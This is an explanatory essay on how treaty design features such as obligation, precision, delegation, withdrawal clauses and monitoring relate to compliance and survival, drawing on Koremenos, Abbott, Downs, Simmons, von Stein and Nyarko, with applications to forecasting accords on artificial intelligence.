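# Treaty design features that predict compliance and survival, and how AI accords score on them

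## Treaties, accords and the study of their design

International agreements are written commitments between states, on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to locust control. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) put the number of agreements and updates then in force at close to 200,000. An accord is any such commitment, whether or not it is legally binding, and a treaty is an accord that binds its parties under international law.

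Governments have begun to write accords about artificial intelligence, and forecasters need to know how much weight to give them. Often forecasters have only the text, which can show how firmly the accord binds, how exactly it states the parties' duties, who checks on them and how a party may leave. They want to predict compliance, which is whether the parties will do what the accord requires, and survival, which is whether it will still be in force, with its main parties inside, five or ten years on. An accord can achieve one without the other, since a treaty may lapse on its appointed date after years of compliance or stay in force for decades while its parties ignore it.

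Predicting compliance and survival from a treaty's text requires evidence about the effects of its design features. Most research on treaty design is instead about why states include those features.

### The life of a treaty

Negotiators agree a text and governments sign it. By signing, a government normally indicates that it accepts the wording and intends to join. The full legal duty comes later, with ratification, which in many countries requires the legislature's consent. Even then, a treaty with many parties usually enters into force only after a set number of states have ratified it. When signing or ratifying, a state may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state alone. Reservations are one reason not to rely on the text alone. In Koremenos's random sample of treaties, states had attached reservations to 32 percent of the human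 rights agreements and 1 percent of the economic ones by the time the agreements entered into force.

Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, and a conflicting domestic law is no excuse. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes the consequences of a breach. The state at fault is legally responsible whether or not it meant to break the rule. It owes reparation, which means restoring the earlier position where possible and otherwise paying money or apologising. Only an injured state may complain. Because these remedies are often hard to obtain, the law also permits proportionate self-help, such as withdrawing equivalent trade concessions or suspending aid. Defences include necessity and a material change in important conditions.

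Parties may amend a treaty or build on it. The ozone regime, for example, began in 1985 with a convention whose duties were binding but mostly vague. Two years later, states added the Montreal Protocol, which had precise and elaborate rules, and they later adopted a procedure for handling non-compliance.

A treaty can end for everyone when a fixed term runs out without renewal, or for one party when that party withdraws. Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that negotiators took from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Many other treaties allow withdrawal after a period of notice. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main code of treaty law, presumes that parties may not withdraw. Expiry can matter as much as a breach. The Strategic Arms Reduction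 Treaty between the United States and Russia ran out in 2009, and neither side could inspect the other's nuclear forces until a successor entered into force over a year later.

A non-binding accord skips most of these stages. Governments adopt it, usually without ratification, and a state that later ignores it has broken no law. Other states can still protest and apply political pressure, but they cannot bring a legal claim. The best-known case is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of commitments on European security. Its parties signalled that it was not an agreement under international law by specifying that it could not go on the UN's treaty register. Abbott and colleagues point out that such signals matter because lawyers presume a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. It is less clear whether the legal difference changes conduct. Abbott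 and colleagues left that to further research, noting only that the care states take over the wording suggests they believe it does.

### Legalization

For decades, scholars of international relations debated whether states could cooperate without a world government, and left the wording of treaties to legal scholars. Two special issues of the journal *International Organization* did much to change that. One, from 2000, dealt with "legalization", which Abbott and colleagues define by three properties. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment is legally binding. Precision is how exactly the text defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is the authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rules or to settle disputes.

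Obligation, precision and delegation are each a matter of degree and can vary independently. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act is moderately precise but has no legal force and delegates little. Rating each property as high or low gives eight combinations, from European Community law (high on all three) to the balance of power (low on all three). Abbott and colleagues warn against reading the list as a strict ranking. For example, they see no general answer to whether a vague legal duty is more legalized than a detailed non-binding plan that an agency helps to carry out. The framework therefore does not settle how to combine the three properties into a single score.

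The definition also deliberately leaves out results. If legalization were defined by compliance, researchers could not test whether it makes states comply. Abbott and colleagues leave out content for a similar reason, since a declaration and a treaty can make identical demands. An accord's legalization is therefore separate from its depth, which is how far it asks parties to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Abbott and colleagues also do not claim that harder law is better. Looser forms may suit parties whose interests diverge.

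### Rational design and the types of cooperation problem

Legalization is a vocabulary for describing agreements. A year later Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, offered an explanation of why agreements differ. They presume that states build institutions to serve their own ends, so that differences in design reflect differences in the problems states face. They pick out five features:

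- Membership: who may join. The G7 admits only rich countries, the UN nearly everyone.
- Scope: which issues the agreement covers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ties a ban on acquiring weapons to help with peaceful nuclear technology.
- Centralization: whether a single body performs important tasks. The task may be as light as collecting statistics, as the International Monetary Fund does.
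- Control: how the parties take collective decisions, including who holds a veto.
- Flexibility: how the rules adapt to new circumstances. An escape clause lets a party suspend a duty for a time while the rest of the agreement stands. A fixed term forces the parties to renegotiate the whole.

Koremenos and colleagues try to explain these choices with four variables: enforcement, distribution, the number of actors and uncertainty, which comes in three kinds. Together the variables describe the cooperation problem, the obstacle an agreement has to overcome. The researchers derive sixteen conjectures from them, each linking one variable to one design feature while holding everything else constant.

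| Problem | What it consists of | Design that Koremenos and colleagues expect |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Parties gain by cheating even though all gain from cooperation | Restricted membership, wider scope, more centralization |
| Distribution | Several bargains are possible and parties prefer different ones | Inclusive membership, wider scope, more flexibility |
| Number of actors | Many states matter to the issue, often with unequal power | Wider scope, more centralization, less control for each state (but more for the largest contributors), less flexibility |
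| Uncertainty about behaviour | Parties cannot tell whether others comply | More centralization |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | Parties do not know what the agreement will cost or bring them | More centralization, more control for each state, more flexibility |
| Uncertainty about preferences | Parties do not know what others really want | Restricted membership |

The last row depends on the burden of joining. If joining requires sacrifices, only states that value the agreement's goals will join, so membership reveals something about their intentions. Some rows conflict. When an issue has both an enforcement problem, which calls for a small membership, and a distribution problem, which calls for a large one, negotiators have to address one of the problems by other means, such as linking the issue to a second one.

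Enforcement affects compliance most directly. Koremenos and colleagues measure the severity of an enforcement problem by the discount factor, the weight a state gives to future gains relative to present ones. In the textbook case, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state gets R each round from mutual cooperation and T once from cheating a cooperating partner. After any breach, both sides stop cooperating for good and get P each round. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least (T − R) / (T − P). With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Raising the one-time gain from cheating to 9 raises it to 0.75. As that gain grows, states must be more patient to cooperate, and treaties must rely more on inspections and penalties.

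Koremenos and colleagues assume that states are mostly patient enough for future gains to support cooperation. They treat this as a general condition of modern interdependence and set aside crises in which immediate incentives far outweigh longer-term ones. For some AI accords, whether states are that patient may be in dispute. The assumption would not hold for a government that expected a lasting lead from being the first to break a limit on AI development. But it would easily hold for an accord on a common format for reporting AI incidents, because parties have little reason to depart from a format once they have settled on it.

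### Koremenos's thesis and her sample

In her 2016 book, Koremenos used this approach to argue that states will comply only if an agreement's design fits its underlying cooperation problem and the characteristics of its members. If the problem is a prisoner's dilemma and the treaty has no suitable provision for settling disputes or punishing breaches, she says, states will cheat, and often they will not even ratify. She contrasts this with the view of the lawyers Thomas Franck and Abram and Antonia Chayes, who put more weight on the legitimacy of rules and on persuasion while states make and run a treaty. If she is right, a bad fit is grounds for predicting failure, though a good fit would not guarantee success.

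Koremenos (2013), in an article also titled *The Continent of International Law*, refined the list of problems and counted twelve. The additions include the commitment problem, in which a government wants to bind itself or its successors, and the wish to export a norm to other countries. The book also corrects some of the original conjectures. For instance, centralization turns out not to be necessary for dealing with uncertainty about behaviour.

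The evidence is a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the UN Treaty Series, the published register of treaties. In a working paper on the project's early stages, Koremenos (2009) explains that she listed every agreement under chosen subject headings and shuffled the list with a random number generator. She excluded agreements with only one state as a party, those that merely carried out another agreement, and those too vague for anyone to observe performance even in principle.

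Trained coders then answered more than 500 questions about each text, including its provisions on membership, monitoring, dispute settlement, duration and withdrawal. At least two people coded every agreement independently, and on average they disagreed on about 4 percent of the quantitative questions. A separate team judged which cooperation problems lay behind the agreement, using its substantive goals and background research on the states and the issue. If the same people had done both jobs, they might have seen an inspection clause and inferred that the parties feared cheating, which would have made the test of the theory circular.

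In a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Öresund, the strait between them, for example, the second team found uncertainty about behaviour, because nobody can reliably see wastewater discharges with the naked eye. They also found uncertainty about the state of the world, because neither government knew how much pollution the water could take, and an enforcement problem, because towns and firms would save money by treating less of their waste. *Coding rules* (2016), an appendix to the book, gives a simple test for enforcement problems, which is whether one state would want to defect if the other did. States often would under a treaty limiting weapons, but they would have no reason to under one on women's right to vote. The coders also counted cases in which private firms had a motive to cheat even if their government had none, as is likely with AI accords. Coding the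 problems takes judgement, and Koremenos concedes that it is much less straightforward than coding the texts.

Random sampling guards against generalizing from famous cases. *The COIL sample* (2016), the book's chapter on the data, observes that scholars who study the World Trade Organization see prisoner's dilemmas throughout economic cooperation, while those who study the best-known human rights conventions see none in theirs. In the early sample of 145 agreements that Koremenos reported in 2009, coders found an enforcement problem in 29 percent of the economic agreements and 30 percent of the human rights ones, though the latter figure rests on only about two dozen agreements. The sample also gives forecasters base rates. About half of the agreements provide for settling disputes and just over half for monitoring, so an AI treaty that lacks either provision is not unusual.

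AI accords fit this population imperfectly. The sample omits informal agreements, which excludes any counterpart of the Helsinki Final Act and any non-binding declaration on AI. The 2009 account has subject headings for investment, agricultural commodities and disarmament, among others, but none for technology.

### Why states choose a feature, and whether it works

Koremenos and colleagues say that their main purpose is to explain design, and the 2016 book has the same focus. Its coders recorded the problem behind each agreement and the provisions in its text, and Koremenos tested whether the two match. She reports that they usually do, and that most agreements that need a punishment provision to hold together contain one. This is good evidence that negotiators act as though such provisions matter. The tests did not measure what the parties did afterwards, so the thesis about compliance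 goes beyond what they show.

Inferring that a design feature works because states chose it assumes that states know what works. Perhaps they do, on average, since they bargain hard over these clauses and have long experience of them. But Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that many attempts at design fail because states misread their situation or misjudge how others will respond. If states do choose well, they will put inspections and penalties where the temptation to cheat is greatest, so a simple comparison could find more cheating under the stricter treaties. This is one form of selection effect, a misleading correlation that arises from states' own choices.

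Koremenos (2014), in a conference paper on informal punishment, argues that states may deliberately leave an important provision out of a treaty and rely on informal means of punishment. She uses this to explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty omits punishment while the coffee agreements of the 1960s spelled it out in great detail, even though nuclear weapons were at least as serious a concern. A forecaster who finds no penalties in an AI accord therefore has to ask whether the parties expect no punishment or expect to punish one another informally.

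## Measuring compliance and survival

Compliance and survival can come apart, and both differ from effectiveness, which is the change in conduct or outcomes that an agreement causes.

The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of American and Soviet land-based intercontinental missile launchers. The United States was building no new ones, and the Soviet Union was free to finish those it had started. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use the case to show that two governments can comply with a treaty by carrying on as before. Compliance can also fail to bring the intended result. Members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to its quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high (Chayes and Chayes, 1993, *On Compliance*).

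The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the fleets of the main naval powers from 1923, stayed in force until the end of 1936 even though several parties broke it. By contrast, the United States observed the ban on a nationwide missile defence in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 for almost thirty years. It gave notice in December 2001 and left six months later, though nothing in its compliance record had indicated that it would.

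### Why states keep most treaties

Many international lawyers believe that states keep most of their treaties most of the time. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone could prove it. To calculate a general rate, a researcher would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Chayes and Chayes adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply, and give three reasons for it. Recalculating costs and benefits takes officials' time, so following the existing rule is the default. States also help write the treaties they join, and long bargaining within and between governments brings the text closer to their interests. Finally, officials feel an obligation to obey the law, and other states react more angrily to a breach than to the same act when no treaty forbids it.

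On this view, which critics call managerial, deliberate cheating is the exception. Most breaches come from ambiguous wording, a state's lack of money or administrative capacity, or social and economic changes outside its control. The remedies are better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. Sanctions are costly and hard to target, and in practice only major powers can impose them. Chayes and Chayes add that parties accept less than strict compliance if they find the level acceptable given the treaty regime's purpose. A forecasting question about whether states "comply" therefore needs a stated threshold.

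Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high but dispute the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. To interpret a compliance rate, a researcher has to know the treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions at signing or from the trend beforehand.

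They use a model of a tariff treaty to show why deeper treaties should need more enforcement. Without a treaty, each of two states would set a tariff of 100 percent. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only penalty is to suspend cooperation for a number of periods, and the cheater's loss from the suspension must at least equal its gain from cheating. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of suspension can support a cut of 5 percent. Even permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

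Their historical evidence is more mixed. Most of the arms control agreements they examine required little. They cite research finding that the original Montreal Protocol largely recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. In trade, enforcement grew stronger as agreements grew deeper. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a party to a dispute could block a ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, created when governments agreed on deeper trade liberalisation, made the adoption of rulings and the right to retaliate almost automatic. However, three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War required deep cuts without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues largely discount these treaties because the Soviet system that would have kept building weapons was collapsing. That is reasonable, but it removes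 the clearest counterexamples.

The Washington Naval Treaty gives Downs and colleagues a better case against the managerial account of breaches. Unclear wording does not explain why a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each 20 percent larger than announced, though it could explain some of the dispute over Japan's Pacific islands, since the treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification". According to a historian they cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics limited its response to the rest. More openness would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on the violations it revealed.

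Downs and colleagues conceded that their argument fails if few important treaties involve a real temptation to cheat, and they saw no practical way to count those that do. Koremenos's coders later found an enforcement problem behind some agreements but not others, so the managerial view and its critics may be right about different treaties. The managerial view fits an AI accord on reporting formats quite well. But high average compliance with other treaties is weak evidence that states would comply with one that stops a leading developer from training a model it badly wants to train.

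### Who joins a treaty

Selection affects which states join a treaty as well as what the treaty says. Suppose that 100 states may join a treaty, and that 60 would follow its rule and 40 would break it whether or not they joined. Of the 60, 54 join, as do 6 of the 40. Among the 60 members, 54 comply (90 percent), while among the 40 non-members, 6 do (15 percent). Simply comparing the two groups would suggest that the treaty raised compliance by 75 percentage points, even though it changed no state's conduct.

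The comparison is still useful for prediction. Learning that a state has joined raises the estimated chance that it follows the rule from 60 to 90 percent. But the comparison does not show that pressing a reluctant state to join would make it comply, or that a member will keep complying after it loses its own reasons to do so.

Political scientists have argued over a real case of this kind, Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Each member decides when to accept and cannot formally take the promise back. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that states that had accepted were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than other states, after allowing for economic conditions and other measurable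 influences. She argued that a government that accepts stakes its reputation with the markets and so has more to lose by breaking its promise.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26 percent) and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76 percent). But much of the change came before signature. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. This fits the IMF's practice of pressing members to remove restrictions before signing.

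Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore estimated one equation for whether a state signs and separate equations for whether signatories and non-signatories impose restrictions. She allowed the unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on restrictions. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that led states to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. With this correction, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a state lifted them and had almost no effect in later years. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens states, because the effort of qualifying keeps out those that would not comply.

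In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that meant to comply when it signed may later be tempted to break the rule, and its promise may then hold it back. They also argued that governments may change their policies because they are about to sign, in which case part of the earlier fall is an effect of the treaty.

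Their statistical objections are serious. Von Stein's signing equation includes a variable that marks the years after signature. By construction, that variable predicts membership perfectly, so a model of this type has no valid estimate. They also found that most of the gap between her result and Simmons's came from choices other than the correction for unmeasured selection, especially how each allowed for the time since a state's last restriction. When they reran von Stein's model without that correction, the estimated effect rose only from 10 to 14 points in the first year and from 13 to 16 in the second.

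Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching. For 66 cases of a country signing, they looked for countries that had not signed but had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated probability of signing. They found matches for 42 to 47 cases, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 43. But matching removes only differences that researchers have measured, and von Stein was mainly concerned about unmeasured ones. Simmons and Hopkins used proxies for political will, such as an open capital account, but these proxies may capture only part of it.

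Despite the dispute, some evidence supports an early effect of signing, though its size and duration are uncertain. All the estimates are much smaller than the raw gap of 50 points, although they are not strictly comparable with it. A forecaster should therefore attribute most of a raw difference between members and non-members to who joined. A forecaster can infer more from membership when joining demands more of a government. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, distinguishes burdens that a government takes on before joining, which screen out the insincere, from penalties it faces after a breach, which can change its behaviour. A government that signs an AI declaration without giving anything up reveals little about what it will do.

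### Selection in the choice of clauses

States also choose which clauses to include, and this selection can make a useful provision look harmful. Suppose negotiators write 50 treaties on easy problems and 50 on hard ones. Parties comply with 90 percent of the easy treaties, with or without inspections. They comply with 50 percent of the hard ones without inspections and 70 percent with them. Negotiators know where cheating is likely, so they put inspections in 40 of the hard treaties and only 10 of the easy ones.

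| | Hard treaties kept | Easy treaties kept | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With inspections | 28 of 40 | 9 of 10 | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Without inspections | 5 of 10 | 36 of 40 | 41 of 50 (82%) |

Inspections appear to lower compliance by 8 points, although they raise it by 20 points wherever cheating is a real danger. A drug would look worse than it is for the same reason if a researcher compared the health of people who chose to take it with that of people who did not, since sick people are more likely to take it. Von Stein's equations cover this case too. Ordinary methods understate a commitment's effect if the unmeasured factors that lead a state to accept it also make the state more likely to break the rule.

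The bias can also run the other way. States that already intend to comply lose little by accepting inspectors, so strict clauses may be more common in treaties that the parties would have kept anyway. A forecaster who knows only the raw correlation cannot tell which bias is larger. Comparing treaties that address the same kind of problem at a similar depth helps, but measures of problem type and depth are rough.

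### How often allies honour their promises in war

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances in war range from under a quarter to about three quarters, depending heavily on which cases the researcher counts. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compares most of these estimates.

Two studies from 1980 found that states had joined their allies' wars in 27 and 23 percent of cases. But many alliances only require members to consult or stay neutral, and others cover only certain attackers. For example, the United States had limited its duty under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression, so India's war with Pakistan in 1971 did not trigger it. Leeds and colleagues compared states' conduct with what each treaty required, and found that states had kept their promises in 74.5 percent of cases in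 wars before 1945. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) also gives about 75 percent. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann 2018) applied a similar method to wars up to 2003 and found a rate of 50 percent. The newest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025), is about two thirds over two centuries, with a lower rate after 1945.

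| Study | Cases | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies from 1980 | Allies of states at war, up to 1965 | 27% and 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | Specific promises triggered by war, before 1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | Specific promises triggered by war, 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | Defence pacts only, 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | Alliances triggered by war, about 200 years | About two thirds |

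The later period lowers the average sharply. Storm's case counts and percentages imply that allies honoured defence pacts in 36 of 59 cases before 1945 but only 6 of 43 from 1945 to 2003.

That fall may overstate how much less dependable allies have become, because researchers count each triggered commitment separately, so one war can produce several failures. The United States had defence commitments to both sides in the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, and the dataset records two breaches, although the US could not have fought for both. Chiba and colleagues attribute the lower rate for multilateral alliances after 1945 to a small number of closely related cases. The coding also counts a commitment as honoured only if the ally enters the war, with at least 1,000 troops or 100 battle deaths. Arms supplies or a show of force do not count, although most US bilateral defence treaties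 oblige each party only to act against the common danger in line with its constitution.

Selection also affects measures of alliance compliance. War tested 53 percent of the alliances active before 1945, but only 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003. An alliance that deters every attack never enters the data, and attackers may choose to challenge alliances that already look weak. Nieman and Gibler, two political scientists, argue that democracies seem to be better allies partly because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody calls on them to keep their promises.

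All these rates describe allies' conduct once war has triggered a promise, not the chance that an ally will break its word in a given year. The same distinction matters when forecasting compliance with an AI accord. If a government observes a limit on model training for five years but has no wish to exceed it, a compliance rate based on those years would be a poor guide to its conduct once it wanted to exceed the limit.

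### Hazard and the Cox model

An alliance can also end in peacetime, when a member breaks it off or the parties let it lapse. To study survival, researchers record how long each agreement lasts and estimate the hazard, the rate at which agreements of a given age end. If 10 of 100 treaties end in their first year and 9 in their second, the hazard is 10 percent in both years, because only 90 treaties remained at the start of the second. At a constant hazard of 5 percent a year, a treaty has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

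Many treaties are still in force when a study stops, and the researcher knows only that they have lasted at least that long. Leaving them out would make treaties look shorter-lived than they are. Hazard models keep them in the count of surviving treaties until the last date observed. The most common of these is the Cox model:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ)

Here h(t | x) is the hazard at age t for an agreement with features x₁ to xₖ. The baseline hazard, h₀(t), is the hazard when every feature equals zero, and it can vary with age in any pattern. Each β measures how strongly a feature is associated with the agreement ending. For a feature that is present (1) or absent (0), exp(β) is the hazard ratio, the hazard with the feature divided by the hazard without it.

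Suppose a clause has a β of −0.69, which gives a hazard ratio of about 0.5, and 80 percent of otherwise similar treaties without the clause last ten years. In a Cox model, the survival rate with the clause is the rate without it raised to the power of the hazard ratio, which here is 0.80 to the power 0.5, or about 89 percent. Halving the hazard therefore cuts the chance of ending within ten years from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

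Survival methods can model the time until a state accepts an obligation, as well as the time until an agreement ends. Simmons used a Cox model to study when states accepted Article VIII, and Simmons and Hopkins later added variables to it. They found that states with open capital accounts signed at 5.33 times the rate of other states. Members of GATT or the WTO signed at 2.05 times the rate of non-members, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Other researchers have used survival methods to study broken alliances and the durability of US treaties.

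A hazard ratio is as open to selection effects as a compliance rate. If governments put easy exits into the treaties they trust least, those treaties may end sooner even if the exit clauses have no effect. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an ending. A treaty that its parties replace with a stronger one has legally ended, but few people would call it a failure.

The basic Cox model also assumes that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same amount throughout a treaty's life. Some of the clauses that matter most to survival don't fit this assumption well. A fixed term concentrates the risk at the expiry date. A waiting period, during which no party may give notice of withdrawal, rules out lawful exit at first and has no direct effect afterwards. A single hazard ratio averages over these changes. For an accord with a three-year waiting period and a one-year notice period, a forecaster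 should put the chance of lawful withdrawal at zero for the first four years and estimate the later years separately.

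## Legal obligation

Abbott and colleagues divide legal obligation into six grades, from an unconditional duty to an explicit statement that the parties intend no legal duty.

| Grade | What marks it | Accord | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty | Mandatory language and other signs that the parties meant to bind themselves | Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations | Embassy archives "shall be inviolable at any time and wherever they may be" |
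| Political treaty | Parties tacitly expect the duty to lapse if interests or circumstances change | Some formally binding treaties | None, because the condition is unwritten |
| Conditional duty | Reservations, escape clauses or duties that depend on circumstances | Framework Convention on Climate Change | Parties must act on emissions after considering their "development priorities, objectives, and circumstances" |
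| Hortatory duty | A binding text that asks only for effort | Articles of Agreement of the IMF | Members must "endeavor" to adopt certain policies and "seek to promote" stability |
| Norm without law-making authority | Recommendations, guidelines and declarations from bodies that cannot legislate | Universal Declaration of Human Rights | "Everyone has the right to life, liberty and security of person" |
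| Denial of legal intent | The text rules out a legal duty | Forest Principles of 1992 | "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles" |

A clause can sound more or less binding than it is. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights states its norms without qualification, but the UN General Assembly, which adopted it, has no power to legislate. The IMF's articles are binding but in places require members only to try. A forecaster therefore has to check the status of the document first and then the wording of each important clause, since one treaty can contain several grades of obligation. If the text doesn't state its status, lawyers infer the parties' intent from its form, its negotiating history and the nature of its commitments. Political treaties are the hardest to identify because their text looks unconditional.

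Many writers call binding commitments hard law and non-binding ones soft law, but Abbott and colleagues reserve "hard law" for commitments with strong delegation as well as strong obligation. Under their definition, a binding treaty that leaves each party to interpret its own duties can count as soft. The words "binding" and "non-binding" avoid this ambiguity.

### Precision and domestic approval

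A binding duty can be vague. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, and it is hard to tell when a party has failed to do so. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies are precise but not legally binding. Still, precision and legal force are related in practice. According to the US State Department's manual, a very general undertaking with no criteria for performance is often a sign that the parties did not intend a legal duty.

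Whether an accord is legally binding is also separate from how a country approves it at home. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko) describes three routes by which the United States can bind itself. A "treaty" in the narrow sense of the US Constitution needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in both houses of Congress, which usually authorize such agreements in advance through a broad statute. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own powers. All three are binding treaties under international law, which makes no distinction between them.

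### Why binding accords might last longer

Binding accords are usually harder to adopt, and that difficulty may reveal which governments are serious. Yoo (2011) argues in *Rational Treaties* that Senate-approved treaties signal more commitment at the outset because winning two thirds of the Senate takes more political capital. The signal works only if approval takes enough political capital to deter uncommitted governments but not so much that it deters committed ones. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 units of political capital to a president who means to keep it and 3 to one who expects to drop it soon. If approval takes 5 units, only the committed president will seek it, and other states can tell the two apart. If approval takes 2, both will seek it and it reveals nothing. Ratification by a government that controls its own legislature may therefore be weak evidence of commitment.

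Even if a binding accord works as a signal, it may reflect only what a government already intended to do. If states reserve binding accords for promises they mean to keep, those accords will last longer than nonbinding ones even if being legally binding has no effect. Von Stein made a similar argument about Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty.

Another argument is that breaking a binding promise has worse consequences for a state. Köppel and Sprinz (2019), in *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, set out the reasoning: a state in breach may lose its reputation as a reliable partner or face retaliation, and legal status leaves it less room to reinterpret the promise to suit itself. But a state that breaks a non-binding promise also has a moral and political burden to justify itself, as the lawyer Michael Waibel noted at a Council of Europe panel. The difference in consequences may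 be small. Köppel and Sprinz cite a 2011 study by Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, which found that states complied with binding rules at best marginally more often than with non-binding ones.

Binding treaties also tend to involve legislatures and courts. Once a legislature writes a treaty's duties into domestic law, courts can enforce them against violators such as a polluting factory, and officials can cite the treaty to justify spending on carrying it out. Non-binding accords have this support only if a country chooses to enact their terms.

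In the United States, though, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway argues that Senate approval makes a commitment less reliable. Some treaties take effect in domestic law only if Congress passes a further act after ratification, which it may never do. Hathaway also thinks a president can withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty without Congress, but not from a congressional-executive agreement. Yoo agrees that congressional-executive agreements are harder to end. If they are right, Senate-approved treaties should not last longer than congressional-executive agreements, even though they are harder to approve.

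### Nyarko's study of American agreements

Nyarko tested these rival predictions on 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. About 5 percent had gone through the Senate as treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the State Department's annual list of agreements it considers in force. One in five of the 7,966 ended during the study, after 7.3 years on average.

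Nyarko estimated five Cox models of the hazard. The simplest only compared treaties with executive agreements. The others added controls for the president who signed, 38 subject areas, the partner country, and the president's political position, such as the party's share of Senate seats. Treaties had a significantly lower hazard in all five models, and the result held in a second type of survival model. The data did not separate sole executive agreements from congressional-executive ones, so Nyarko also assumed that the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements were sole executive agreements and found that treaties still lasted longer when these were excluded.

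The working paper illustrates the gap with a "typical" agreement, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Reagan. It puts the probability of ending within the window at 15 percent for a treaty and 50 percent for an executive agreement. However, those figures come from a graph of the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole period, not a probability. A cumulative hazard of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − exp(−H), so 0.15 and 0.50 become about 14 and 39 percent. These nearly match the 14 and 40 percent that Nyarko takes from the survival curves, and they are better for forecasting. They imply a hazard ratio of about 0.3.

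The study appeared in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2019. Cambridge University Press, the journal's publisher, likewise says the main finding is that treaties last longer than comparable congressional-executive agreements.

Nyarko attributes the gap to signalling, but the direct test of that explanation is weak. If the signal is credible because treaties are politically difficult to get through the Senate, their advantage should be largest when the president has little support there. Nyarko measured support by multiplying each party's seats by how uniformly its members voted, then subtracting the opposition's score from that of the president's party. The treaty coefficient was −1.315 when support was low and −1.171 when it was high, or hazard ratios of about 0.27 and 0.31. The difference is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary because the president's party usually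 held between 45 and 55 seats and could never reach two thirds alone.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko's study treats planned endings as failures. The United States and Taiwan, for example, made four agreements on sales of American farm products between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. Their cooperation continued even though each agreement was short. Among the 76 agreements in Koremenos's sample that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. Nyarko's controls for subject and country may remove some of this difference, but the models do not include intended duration. Nyarko argues in defence that parties may choose an end date partly because they doubt a commitment's reliability. That is plausible for some agreements, but not for sales of goods such as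 surplus cotton.

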